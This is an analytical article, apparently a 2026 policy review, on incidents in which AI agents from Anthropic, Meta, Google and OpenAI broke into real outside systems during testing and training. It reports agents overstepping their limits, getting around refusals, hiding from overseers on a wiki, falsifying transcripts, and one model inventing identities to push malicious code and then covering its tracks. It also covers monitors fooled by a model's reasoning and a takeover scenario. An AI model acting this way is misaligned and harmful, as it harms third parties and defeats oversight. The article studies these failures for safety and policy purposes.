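The case for an operational failure is still fairly strong, because small changes to the tests made a large difference. When the researchers gave the research model a way to end the task without penalty, it quit every time within four turns of losing its target. When asked, Opus 4.7 usually said that the company was real but that it had permission to attack. A notice that access was forbidden cut the share of replays in which it acted against the real site from about 69% to 23%, and nearly all the remaining activity was just reading. A firmer note from the operator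 stopped the activity completely. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* therefore treats the incidents as a problem in the supply chain for evaluations rather than independent failures of the models.

That reading explains how the models ended up on real systems, but not why Opus 4.7 deleted an account on a site it had recognised as real, or why models behave so differently in the same faulty test. In Anthropic's simulated version of the exercise, which had no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5, 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1 and 12% for Claude Sonnet 5. The exact rates mean little, because the simulation software actively tries to provoke bad behaviour and a model that calls the setting fake is correct, but a gap that wide must come largely from the models.

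In a separate case, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* notes that the model's internet access was intentional this time, so an accidental connection cannot have been the cause.

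### A training decision and a monitor that failed

Anthropic did not find a definite root cause for the biased reasoning, but it identified a decision that probably made Mythos 5 worse. It trained one version of the model partly on tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason, and rewarded it only for accepting failure. It left these tasks out of a second version because of weak evidence that they made the model lazy. Anthropic chose the second version because staff found it much more usable and it scored only slightly worse on the alignment tests of the time. The company now considers leaving out the tasks a mistake.

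The assessment also tested whether Anthropic's safeguards would have caught the breaches. The cyber classifiers on its public models would have blocked all three incidents disclosed in July, as well as the tests themselves. The monitor that Anthropic uses to review internal activity after the fact flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that everything was simulated. When the researchers removed that reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the figure rose to about 50%. This suggests that monitors that read chains of thought, such as OpenAI's, should also evaluate the actions without the model's explanation.

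Telling a model clearly which systems it may touch may be less effective than Anthropic hoped in July. When the researchers reminded Mythos 5 to touch only the systems named in its task, it stopped at once in 90% of replays. With three turns between the reminder and the harmful action, it stopped in only 40%. The original run lasted almost 1,900 actions. A rule in the opening instructions might work better than a reminder halfway through, but a developer would be unwise to rely on it alone.

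Most of these findings are Anthropic's judgement of its own models. Language models did much of the grading, and staff could not check every result by hand. Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation, with an initial term of eight weeks. The agreement gives METR wide access to staff and transcripts, including transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

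### The fourth incident, from January

In August, while collecting material for METR, Anthropic found that its first search had missed some transcripts. These included a fourth breach, which the company disclosed in September. The breach occurred in January 2026, three months before the earliest of the others, and involved an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4.6.

The model had accidentally made its own practice target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task, but the command failed because of a fault in Anthropic's harness, and seven more attempts also failed. It then reached the internet and broke into a third party's machine, where it gained administrator access, collected more credentials, changed settings to make the system easier to enter and read one person's private information. It stopped only when it ran out of computing budget.

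Anthropic is less worried about this incident than the others because the model repeatedly tried to quit. But the model never raised the question of whether it was allowed to attack the machine, and only about 1% of its reasoning raised the possibility that the machine's owner was not involved in the exercise. Anthropic has studied this incident in less depth than the first three.

The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and tests unrelated to hacking. An automated first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. Anthropic reports that this search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. The search is much better evidence than the July review, which had covered only runs where the company already suspected internet access, but it depends on Claude recognising misconduct by Claude.

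### Meta's Muse Spark

A similar breach involving Meta became public on 5 August, when Mann reported in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* that Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into an unnamed company and changed its internal systems. Meta confirmed the breach the same day but did not name the model. It blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular and said the model had exploited a vulnerability in a third party's service.

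Griffin and Metz report in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing* that Meta had learned of the breach from Irregular. Irregular later said it had told all the developers involved in late July, which would mean that Meta knew for a week or two before it spoke publicly. Gold (2026), *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, quotes Irregular calling the cause the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed.

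Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 in July, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta’s Muse Spark 1.1 hacked an external organization during cybersecurity test* (2026), but Meta's August statement did not date the test, so the breach may have happened before or after the release. In a letter to Meta on 7 August, Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) treated the incident as an example of the risks of using pre-release models internally. The office asked when Meta detected the breach, when it told the victim and whether it told any federal agency. Meta has promised a full retrospective once it has the facts.

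### Google's Gemini

Google's case became public on Friday 18 September, when the company confirmed a Wall Street Journal report. A Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May, during tests that Irregular ran on its own infrastructure. As in Anthropic's first incident, the fictional target shared its name with a real business, and someone had left the internet connection open.

In one run, the model guessed a password and got into the real company's service. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* recounts that in two other runs, the model searched the web for the company's name and found other companies' credentials in public repositories. It used those credentials to enter two more systems. Kerns (2026) reports in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* that the model retrieved no information from any of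 the three systems.

Accounts of Google's delay differ. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* says in its headline that Google "kept it quiet for months". The most precise dates come from the Wall Street Journal's reporting, which ANI's *Google’s Gemini breaks out of test environment to hack three external firms* summarises. Irregular told Google about the break-ins in late July, after the Hugging Face breach had come to light. Google therefore knew about them for seven or eight weeks before it confirmed them, about four months after they happened. It made them public only after the newspaper asked. Google says it informed the three companies and federal authorities, but has not said when.

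Google said the incidents did not warrant disclosure because the model caused no damage and stopped each time it detected that it had entered a real company's systems. Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said that "the model acted appropriately". Google also compared the incidents to a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders to find flaws in its systems, but these three companies had not invited anyone to look for flaws.

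If Google's account is right, its model stopped all three times, which is better behaviour than Opus 4.7 showed. But the model had already guessed a password or used someone else's credentials before it stopped. Anthropic's replays also show that a model can stop once and carry on in most repeats of the same situation. Outsiders cannot check Google's claim because the company has not named the model or the victims. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* adds only that the model was not Google's latest, which does not establish whether it was a pre-release model in May.

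### Irregular's role and the late discovery

On 4 August, OpenAI disclosed a similar case, separate from the Hugging Face breach. During a capture-the-flag test, its model broke into a real website with the same name as the fictional target (Hamit, 2026, *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test*). That test also used Irregular's environment, so the firm was involved in breaches by models from four developers.

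| | Anthropic, first three incidents | Anthropic, fourth incident | Meta | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran the test | Anthropic, in Irregular's environment | Anthropic, in Irregular's environment | Irregular, working with Meta | Irregular |
| Model's status | Two production models in pre-release tests, one internal-only | Early snapshot of a later production model | Released in July; status at the time of the test unclear | Unnamed, not the latest |
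| Breach | From April 2026 | January 2026 | No date given | May 2026 |
| Developer knew | 24 July | August | Late July, by Irregular's account | Late July |
| Victims told | From 27 July; one still not reached on 30 July | After discovery, no date given | No date given | No date given |
| What led to disclosure | Anthropic's own review | Gap found in that review | News report | Questions from a newspaper |

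Irregular gave its own account in August in *Addressing Recent Incidents*. It typically runs thousands of simulations on several models within two or three days, including older models for comparison. In the scenario it describes, a malicious employee tries to steal data from a company. Irregular's staff had checked whether the company's invented name was in use but missed a little-known website that used it. Models from several customers later attacked that site, whose security was so poor that most frontier models could easily break in. Opus 4.7 found accounts there that other AI agents had probably left behind. Adding up the victims in each developer's disclosure may therefore count the same company more than once.

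The firm also argued that the public disclosures all concerned the same underlying issue and were "not materially separate incidents". Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, rejected this in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*: "A shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident." Anthropic's disclosure supports his point, since its first three incidents came from three different scenarios and harmed different organisations. Irregular examined only one of those scenarios and did not say how many incidents there were in total. It also said it had waited for all the relevant customers to comment publicly, but Google did not do so until September.

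The companies' mistaken belief that the tests were isolated mattered at least as much as the models' beliefs. Mythos 5 and the research model wrote that the internet around them was simulated. The two Opus models did not write this, but they assumed that anything they could reach was part of the exercise. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular checked that the environment was closed, so nobody was watching for a model that had left it.

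These breaches were all discovered in a search of old records that began after the Hugging Face breach. Irregular says they were hard to spot because they occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns, and in logs already full of the attacks that the tests call for. Telling permitted attacks from forbidden ones is difficult, but a test that is supposed to be offline should produce no internet traffic, and a monitor can check for that without judging what the model is doing. Anthropic has since introduced monitors that halt a test when a model unexpectedly reaches the internet.

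## OpenAI agents on a Medicare portal, a German wiki and GitHub

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI reviewed its old records and found in mid-August 2026 that one of its models had broken into an Australian government website in June. It told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the break-in. OpenAI had already disclosed in July that an unreleased model had posted test results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, against its instructions. In late August, two outside researchers found thousands of messages from OpenAI's agents on a German wiki.

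Only the Australian case was clearly a breach. In the other two, the agents did things nobody had authorised, but there is no good evidence that they got into a third party's system without permission.

### A research question that led to a break-in

The model in the Australian case was experimental and internal-only, and it lacked some of the safeguards of OpenAI's public products. In a statement that IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reprints at length, OpenAI says the event occurred during "internal training and evaluation" but does not specify which. The company gives its models research questions on many subjects to teach them to find and interpret public information. This model had to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria.

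The model had trouble finding the figure. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament in November. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website run by the agency Services Australia. Medicare is Australia's public health insurance system, and researchers use the site to look up totals for health spending and drug subsidies.

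There the model found a flaw that let it run commands on the server without an account. It read internal files and source code, retrieved credentials and wrote files to the server. OpenAI maintains that the model was looking for the spending figure the whole time. The breach happened between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States. KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) gives the date as 18 July, which looks like a mistake.

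The harm was small. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached anyone's medical records, and Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the information "not particularly sensitive". He compared the site's defences to a fence that was not especially high. But Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that, according to Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, the site had repeatedly refused the agent's requests and the agent had found a way around the refusals.

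This case is more troubling in one respect than the breaches at Hugging Face and in Irregular's test environments, because nobody had asked the model to attack anything. It had a library question to answer, and it broke into a server when the ordinary route failed. The other breaches began with an instruction to attack something, so a developer could argue that the model was doing the right kind of task but attacked the wrong target. Better isolation of hacking tests would not have prevented this break-in, because it did not happen during a hacking test.

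### The other government sites

OpenAI's review also found activity at three other Australian agencies. On the day the government announced the breach, Marles called these contacts "entirely normal" and said the models had seen only public information. OpenAI's statement four days later gave a less clear-cut account.

At the Institute of Health and Welfare, the agents tried and failed to get past access controls, and the material they downloaded appears to have been public. At the New South Wales crime statistics bureau, a model used a public mapping tool, which returned job logs and configuration details along with the statistics. In Victoria, agents found an exposed access key and used it to query a health reporting system. OpenAI considers it unclear how much of that information outsiders were supposed to see, so this may or may not have been a breach. The agents had no permission to use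 the key, but the agency that left it exposed was partly responsible for the access.

OpenAI later added a fifth case. TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government* reports that a model researching wildfires had sent specially built queries to the New South Wales parks agency's fire history service and worked out database details the agency had not meant to expose.

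The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI's agents had also probed some US government sites over the summer. Probing means looking for a way in, and it becomes a breach only if the agent gets in. OpenAI has since paused training and evaluation of its most capable models when tools are involved, and it says it will resume only when it is confident in its additional safeguards.

### How Australia found out

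OpenAI's security team had recorded the Medicare breach by 12 August. On 1 September its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Marles in person. Critics have asked why OpenAI did not tell the government at that meeting, according to HotNews.ro's *Ironia OpenAI*, which relays reporting by Guardian Australia.

The notice came nine days later, in an email to an address that Services Australia keeps for security tip-offs from the public. The inbox attracts hoaxes, and staff check it once a day. They saw the email almost 36 hours after it arrived, confirmed the flaw on 15 September and reported it to the Australian Cyber Security Centre the same day. The prime minister's office did not hear of the breach until nine days after the email. Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, said officials were not confident they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI gave them a technical briefing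 on 22 September. Albanese made the breach public two days later.

The email's wording probably made it easy for a hurried reader to miss that OpenAI's own model had exploited the flaw. It said that an OpenAI model had "identified" a "security vulnerability" and recommended that the team responsible for the service investigate, which is how an outside researcher would report a flaw. HotNews.ro reports that an AI system had drafted parts of the text, although people reviewed and sent it.

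OpenAI also said in the email that it had found no evidence of access to credentials. However, OpenAI's statement of 28 September lists credentials among what the model retrieved. OpenAI may have learned more in between, or may have used "credentials" differently in the two documents. Either way, its first notice was unreliable even after a month of internal investigation.

That weakens the main argument for waiting, which is that an early report may be wrong. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologises for the unauthorised access and concedes that the company should have handled its response better. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) notes that OpenAI admitted it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its own investigation.

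Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, repeated the apology in Sydney on 6 October at a parliamentary inquiry into AI. Altman had declined to appear. Kwon called the response "not good enough" and said the company had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). OpenAI now promises to notify affected parties immediately and keep them informed.

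The week before the hearing, OpenAI told the New South Wales government of another hack within 48 hours, according to The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks*. This was probably the wildfire case. It is unclear whether the 48 hours ran from the hack or from when OpenAI noticed it, which would be a much easier standard to meet.

The government shares some of the blame, because its systems did not detect the intrusion and its staff took more than a week to tell their superiors. A government inquiry is examining how the security agencies missed the breach and whether OpenAI committed an offence. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach* that Services Australia has closed the portal, and that the government has since announced plans for an AI safety regulator and a duty on AI companies to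 report hacks.

### The German wiki

DseWiki is a largely dormant German-language wiki for programmers. In May and June 2026, AI agents made more than 15,000 edits to it. They turned parts of the site into a forum where they exchanged ways to complete technical tasks, get round OpenAI's restrictions and hide what they were doing. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco* summarises the Reuters investigation that made the case public on 4 September.

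A moderator began to remove the pages in June. On 19 June, one of the agents warned the others that a deletion sweep was working through the site alphabetically. It suggested a backup page whose name began with "ZZZ", presumably so that the sweep would reach it last. OpenAI first explained publicly what had happened on 5 September, at least eleven weeks after the clean-up began. The moderator had clues, since about half of the usernames, such as "OpenAIResearcher", seemed to refer to OpenAI. But anyone can choose such a name, and a moderator cannot see which company is running an agent.

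Sydney Von Arx, who heads the AI safety non-profit Nightingale, and the AI researcher Cormac Slade Byrd linked the activity to OpenAI in late August, while searching for signs of agents acting without permission. Server logs showed that much of the traffic came from Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI sometimes uses, and that OpenAI employees visited later. This evidence was circumstantial, but on 5 September, the day after the Reuters report, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used wiki sites as message boards.

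OpenAI has not identified the model, so it is unknown whether it was unreleased or a public model with reduced safeguards. The setting was probably a test or a training run. Eastern Eye's *What happens when AI agents learn to hide from humans?* reports that the agents' questions resembled those in AI companies' evaluations, and Reuters described the wiki as a base for cheating in tests. The name of the "ZZZ" page refers to American construction wages, which hints, but does not establish, that the task was similar to the statistical research OpenAI was giving its models in Australia at about the same time.

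Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, called this a hacking attempt, but OpenAI disputes that, citing its own analysis. "Unauthorised action" describes the public facts better, because posting on a communally edited site does not require breaking in, and an attempt to hack is not yet a breach. The agents were still unwelcome, especially once they started making copies of their pages after working out that someone was deleting them.

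OpenAI says the episode was unrelated to the Hugging Face breach. The agents may well have belonged to separate runs, but they behaved the same way. Like the agents on OpenAI's package server in May, they found a place they could write to and began sharing what they knew. Closing one such place does little if the agents can use another, and the internet has many pages that anyone can edit.

Infostart's *A Wikipédiát is megfúrták az OpenAI elszabadult ügynökei, belepiszkáltak ebbe-abba* (2026) reports that the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, checked its systems for rogue agents and found that some linked to OpenAI had edited articles without authorisation. The edits were tests that readers never saw. The agents had also tried and failed to break into a public note-taking tool, and had sent the foundation's sites millions of automated queries, which may have contributed to an outage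 in May. Only the attack on the note-taking tool resembles an attempted breach. If the agents did cause the outage, it would have done more harm to ordinary users than anything that happened on DseWiki.

OpenAI conceded on 5 September that its practices for disclosing misalignment "need to expand", and said the industry had no clear standard for reporting it (The Straits Times, *OpenAI acknowledges ‘wiki incident’, need for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour*, 2026). The industry does lack a clear standard, but that doesn't explain why OpenAI didn't disclose the wiki incident earlier. According to Reuters, OpenAI officials had known about it for weeks and kept it quiet while they dealt with the fallout from Hugging Face. The company denies that its lawyers discouraged staff from investigating. It later filed an incident report with the European Commission.

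### The GitHub posting

On 20 July, the day before it announced its role in the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI disclosed that it had temporarily withdrawn an unreleased model from internal use. The model had made headlines in May for its work in mathematics. In one of several incidents, OpenAI had told it to keep its results on a benchmark (a standard set of test problems) private, but the model forced its way onto the internet and posted them on GitHub, Transformer reports.

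The model was therefore unreleased and in internal use. The task looks like a test, though it is unclear whether it was part of a formal evaluation. According to Transformer, the model got past OpenAI's own restrictions and then published something on GitHub, a site meant for publishing. That was an unauthorised action and a failure of containment, but not a breach of GitHub, since nothing suggests that the model entered any part of the site that was closed to it.

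OpenAI recorded the model's misbehaviour and took it offline until researchers could control it better. Micah Carroll, a safety researcher at the company, later said that OpenAI had improved its safeguards and redeployed the model, at least internally. No law required OpenAI to withdraw the model. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon saw the company's willingness to give up a popular tool, even though this somewhat hindered its own research, as a good sign for safety. The withdrawal was a good sign, and a better one than the company's decision in June to let the ExploitGym run continue. But outsiders cannot judge whether the new safeguards are adequate, because the model has stayed inside the company.

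The disclosure was much slower, coming at least ten weeks after the posting. The posting must therefore have happened by about 11 May, before any agent in OpenAI's Hugging Face timeline had got online and about two months before the July attack. It is unclear how long OpenAI took to notice the posting. When the company publicised the model's mathematical work in May, it did not mention any misalignment.

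### When the clock starts

Reporting rules often set a deadline that runs from the day a company discovers an incident. OpenAI recorded the Medicare breach 55 days after it occurred and sent the email 29 days later. A deadline counted from discovery would have applied only to those 29 days. OpenAI would have been in compliance for the first 55 days because it didn't know it had anything to report.

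OpenAI discovered the June breach in a review it began because of the July breach at Hugging Face. By its own count, the review covered billions of training and evaluation runs. Without the July breach, the June one might still be unknown. A duty to report incidents on discovery therefore depends on how well developers can detect them. It can also reward developers that monitor poorly or keep poor records, because they find fewer incidents and so have fewer to report.

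The owners of the affected systems could not make up for this. Services Australia noticed nothing until OpenAI wrote to it. The wiki's moderator saw the pages but did not know who was behind them. Wikimedia found the agents' traces itself, but only after the earlier cases prompted it to check.

The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* uses the wiki case to argue that a reporting regime has an obvious weakness if it depends on the developer to notice first. The conclusion is right, but the Medicare portal is a clearer example. If OpenAI officials had already known about the wiki for weeks by 4 September, they may have found out before Von Arx and Byrd, who found the messages in late August. In that case, OpenAI's monitoring would still have failed in May and June, but the company would have chosen to stay silent in August. A reporting deadline can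 address that kind of silence, provided that the law counts the event as reportable and someone can establish when the company knew.

OpenAI's own rules leave a lot of room for delay. On 16 September it published a framework for reporting misalignment, along with six reports. None covered the Medicare breach, although the company had emailed Services Australia six days earlier. Under the framework, cases that affect a third party go on a "Slow Track", with an initial public notice "as soon as possible", according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. Delaying public disclosure is sensible because publishing the details of a flaw before the owner has fixed it would help attackers. But the owner needs to know at once, because only the owner can fix the flaw.

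OpenAI says its current monitoring would have detected the Medicare activity and alerted staff for urgent review. It has also replaced live internet access in these research environments with stored copies of web pages. This should be more effective than monitoring because it does not depend on staff responding. Neither change addresses past breaches. Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI is reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025. If that review finds more breaches, a reporting deadline that runs from discovery will start only when each one is found.

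## What the breaches show about risk from internal use

Safety rules and company policies often take effect only when a developer releases a model. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, argues that safeguards must also cover risky uses of advanced models behind closed doors. The case for this view has five steps:

1. A developer's internal models can be more capable than the ones it has released.
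2. Staff often run them with reduced safeguards.
3. The developer monitors some internal uses less closely than its public products, and outsiders cannot monitor them at all.
4. Internal models can reach valuable systems, either the developer's own or, through the internet, other people's.
5. A model can therefore do serious harm before release, and a check at release comes too late.

### Which steps the incidents support

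The breaches give the least support to the claim about capability. OpenAI's internal-only model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use. Anthropic describes its internal research model as roughly equal to Mythos 5, and Google says its model was not its latest. The targets also did not always require much skill to breach. Irregular thought most frontier models could have broken into the little-known website that several of them attacked.

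The claim about capability is still true, but the evidence for it comes from elsewhere. METR spent 11 weeks studying how Anthropic uses AI in its own research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the recent gains in speed came from unreleased models. Staff who used the most capable one estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, roughly double their estimate for Mythos 5. These estimates are rough because they come from informal polls and interviews. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Readers who doubt the size of the gain can still accept that the company has stronger models than it sells.

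The incidents strongly support the claim about safeguards. In every breach during a hacking test, the model was running without its usual classifiers, and the model that broke into the Medicare statistics portal lacked some of the protections on OpenAI's public products. Anthropic's tests suggest that the classifiers that block dangerous autonomous actions in its coding product would have stopped two of the three incidents it disclosed in July, and that its cyber classifiers would have stopped all three.

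Both companies have conceded that they were not monitoring their models closely enough. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that its earlier monitoring did not cover every run in which a model used tools. Anthropic had spent months improving its monitoring of the coding agents its staff use, but says this work left out evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". It generally reviewed only a sample of the transcripts from these evaluations, after the runs had finished.

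The evidence on access is mixed. OpenAI's agents took over an internal server and read hundreds of the company's secrets. The tests that led to the Anthropic, Meta and Google breaches used Irregular's environments, and nothing suggests that those models came close to accessing their developers' networks. But they had an internet connection, so they could reach a great many poorly defended servers.

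The incidents suggest that a check at release comes too late. OpenAI never intended to release the model that carried out most of the Hugging Face attack, so a release check would not have applied to it. Several of the other breaches happened during developers' pre-release tests, so the safety testing was itself dangerous.

In each breach, a model worked for a long time with weakened safeguards, a route to the internet and too little supervision. GPT-5.6 Sol was already public when it joined the attack on Hugging Face, so release status does not fully determine the risk. An outside tester with special access can create the same conditions, as the UK AI Security Institute did in July.

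### Objections

In most of these cases, the testers had told the model to hack something. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is asking Claude to carry out a cyberattack. That may be right for most uses, and an instruction to attack probably does make a breach more likely, but a breach can happen without one. The model that broke into the Medicare portal was looking for a spending figure, and the OpenAI agent that tried to escape in early May was filling in a spreadsheet.

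Testers had also deliberately switched off safeguards, which is a good reason not to expect the same behaviour from the public versions. It does not weaken the argument about internal use, because that argument is partly about developers switching off safeguards.

A third objection is that misconfiguration caused the breaches. This fits the breaches in Irregular's environment, but not the Hugging Face breach, in which agents exploited unknown flaws to get out, or the Medicare breach, in which the model had internet access by design. Misconfiguration also seems too common to dismiss as bad luck. When Anthropic reviewed its recent internal evaluations, it found sandbox misconfigurations that models had used, although none led to a compromise of outside systems. Earlier in the year, it had checked its training environments and flagged over 10% for problems such as broken tasks, misconfiguration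 and rewards for cheating. A developer that runs many environments should assume that some are faulty.

As far as is known, the breaches did not physically injure anyone. The harm consisted of stolen credentials and data, a deleted account and a lot of cleanup. According to experts who spoke to Fortune (2026), OpenAI probably spent between $4 million and $15 million on computing just to investigate the Hugging Face attack. These are ordinary harms for a cyberattack, and they don't prove that internal models can cause a catastrophe. But they could easily have been worse if the agents at Hugging Face had tried to tamper with its public files.

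### How much comfort the low rate gives

The last objection is that breaches were rare. Anthropic's July review found six in 141,006 test runs, or about 1 in 23,500. At that rate, a million similar runs would produce about 43 breaches. This estimate is uncertain because it is based on only six cases. Even if the runs were independent, a standard 95% confidence interval would run from about 16 to 93 breaches per million.

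The January breach brings Anthropic's count to seven runs in four incidents. Dividing those seven by the 481 million transcripts in its wider search gives about 1 in 69 million, which makes breaches look nearly 3,000 times rarer than the earlier rate did. The rate is lower because the wider search covers far more than hacking tests, not because the models became safer.

A more useful figure would be how often a model breaks in when it has the chance. It can only do so if it has a path to outside systems, and it has little reason to look for one if it solves its task quickly. The 141,006 runs were those in which Anthropic thought Claude could have obtained internet access, but some may not have had a working connection. If only one in a hundred did, the rate among those runs would be about 1 in 235, and a developer that accidentally opened the connection for all its tests could see many more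 break-ins.

The calculation also assumes that one run has no effect on another. Four of Anthropic's six breaches came from a single coincidence of names. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in July, and they shared what they found. About 700 took part in the attack, many because another agent had already found a way in. At Anthropic's rate, about two in 50,000 agents would have broken in.

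When runs are linked like this, an average is a misleading measure of the danger. A developer might see nothing for months and then have hundreds of agents attack the same target in a day. Planning for 43 scattered break-ins would prepare it poorly for that. All these figures also include only the breaches that someone found.

### METR's study of agents inside four developers

METR had studied internal agents before any of the breaches became public. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that covered 16 February to 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and shared non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR combined this with its own tests and public documents.

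It examined whether internal agents could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but not the means to make it highly robust against security measures. It predicted that the plausible robustness of such deployments would increase substantially in the following months.

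The Hugging Face attack came about four months later and had some features of a rogue deployment. Agents created administrator accounts, stored attack code on an outside service and worked together for days without OpenAI realising it. But OpenAI had started the runs and supplied the agents' computing power, and no published account describes an agent setting up a copy of itself elsewhere. The attack therefore suggests METR was right to take the risk seriously, but it is not an example of the robust deployment METR was worried about.

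The study also produced METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue of 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intentions. METR drew 18 from its own tests, selecting those that looked most interesting from more than 100 cheating solutions. Another 24 came from public documents, and companies shared two anonymously. In 25 cases the agent both exceeded its task and was deceptive to some degree. In five, it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review.

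The catalogue shows that the behaviour extends well beyond hacking tests, since METR believes most of the 24 public cases happened during real use. It does not show how common the behaviour is, because METR did not sample at random. It also cannot be used to rank the companies, because 21 of the 24 cases come from Anthropic's system cards, which may only mean that Anthropic publishes more. METR cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies failed to catch or chose not to report. A Claude model did part of the grading.

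METR found it somewhat reassuring that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 incidents in the catalogue, since none of the agents had effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs. The July attack weakens that reassurance, because OpenAI's agents put false output into at least 96 transcripts.

The four companies had no right to approve the report, which was an improvement on METR's earlier arrangements. But they could withdraw at any point before approving the release of their information, and METR would not have told the public that they had. METR also admits that its need to maintain good relationships with companies affected its judgement, for example about which redactions to contest. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Readers cannot check whether these decisions were reasonable.

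### The UK AI Security Institute's 122 runs

In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) carried out 122 runs with seven models to compare two simulated networks that it uses for hacking tests. It deliberately ran them with open internet access and the developers' cyber classifiers switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* identifies 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the runs. AISI isn't a developer, so this was not strictly internal use, but the conditions were similar.

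Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, spread over nine of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%). The five other models took no such actions in a combined 44 runs, which is too few to show that any one of them would not.

About 8% of AISI's runs involved a breach or an attempted one, nearly 2,000 times the rate in Anthropic's July review. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Anthropic's rate excludes attempts and all of AISI's agents had internet access, but they show how much a rate depends on the conditions. AISI's figure is also weak because most of the 19 actions came from one sustained line of activity by one agent. An agent also left public messages offering to collaborate and instructions for reusing its accounts, which later agents found and used. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

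In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the change. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm, but it concedes that several cases came close and that avoiding harm depended on human vigilance.

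Faulty tests were part of the cause. In some runs, the instructions misled the agent into believing it had to go beyond its limits to solve the task. But AISI also saw the behaviour in runs where the agent had everything it needed. AISI had not told the agents to stay off outside systems or to avoid deceiving people, because it had not thought this necessary for models trained to behave well.

AISI found the problem much faster than the developers did. Its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. A monitor watching the test itself as it ran might have stopped the agent sooner. AISI plans to introduce one and to tighten its controls on internet access.

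### Cotra's warning and a more sceptical reading

Ajeya Cotra of METR, one of the three outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach, sees it as a major warning. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, she calls focusing only on securing test environments a "losing battle". She argues that agents will be much more capable in six months and, if they have the same motives, will try their hardest to find the remaining holes. She wants common rules, enforced on all developers, so that models are no longer motivated to cheat.

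Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, went further. She felt that the breach was more than halfway from the cheating publicly known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She imagines a group of agents that secretly establishes itself inside an AI company and weakens the systems meant to detect it. The group then recruits newer models and gradually gains control as the company delegates more work to them. She thinks agents will probably be able to start such a group within six months, and fears that future groups will hide too well to give another clear warning.

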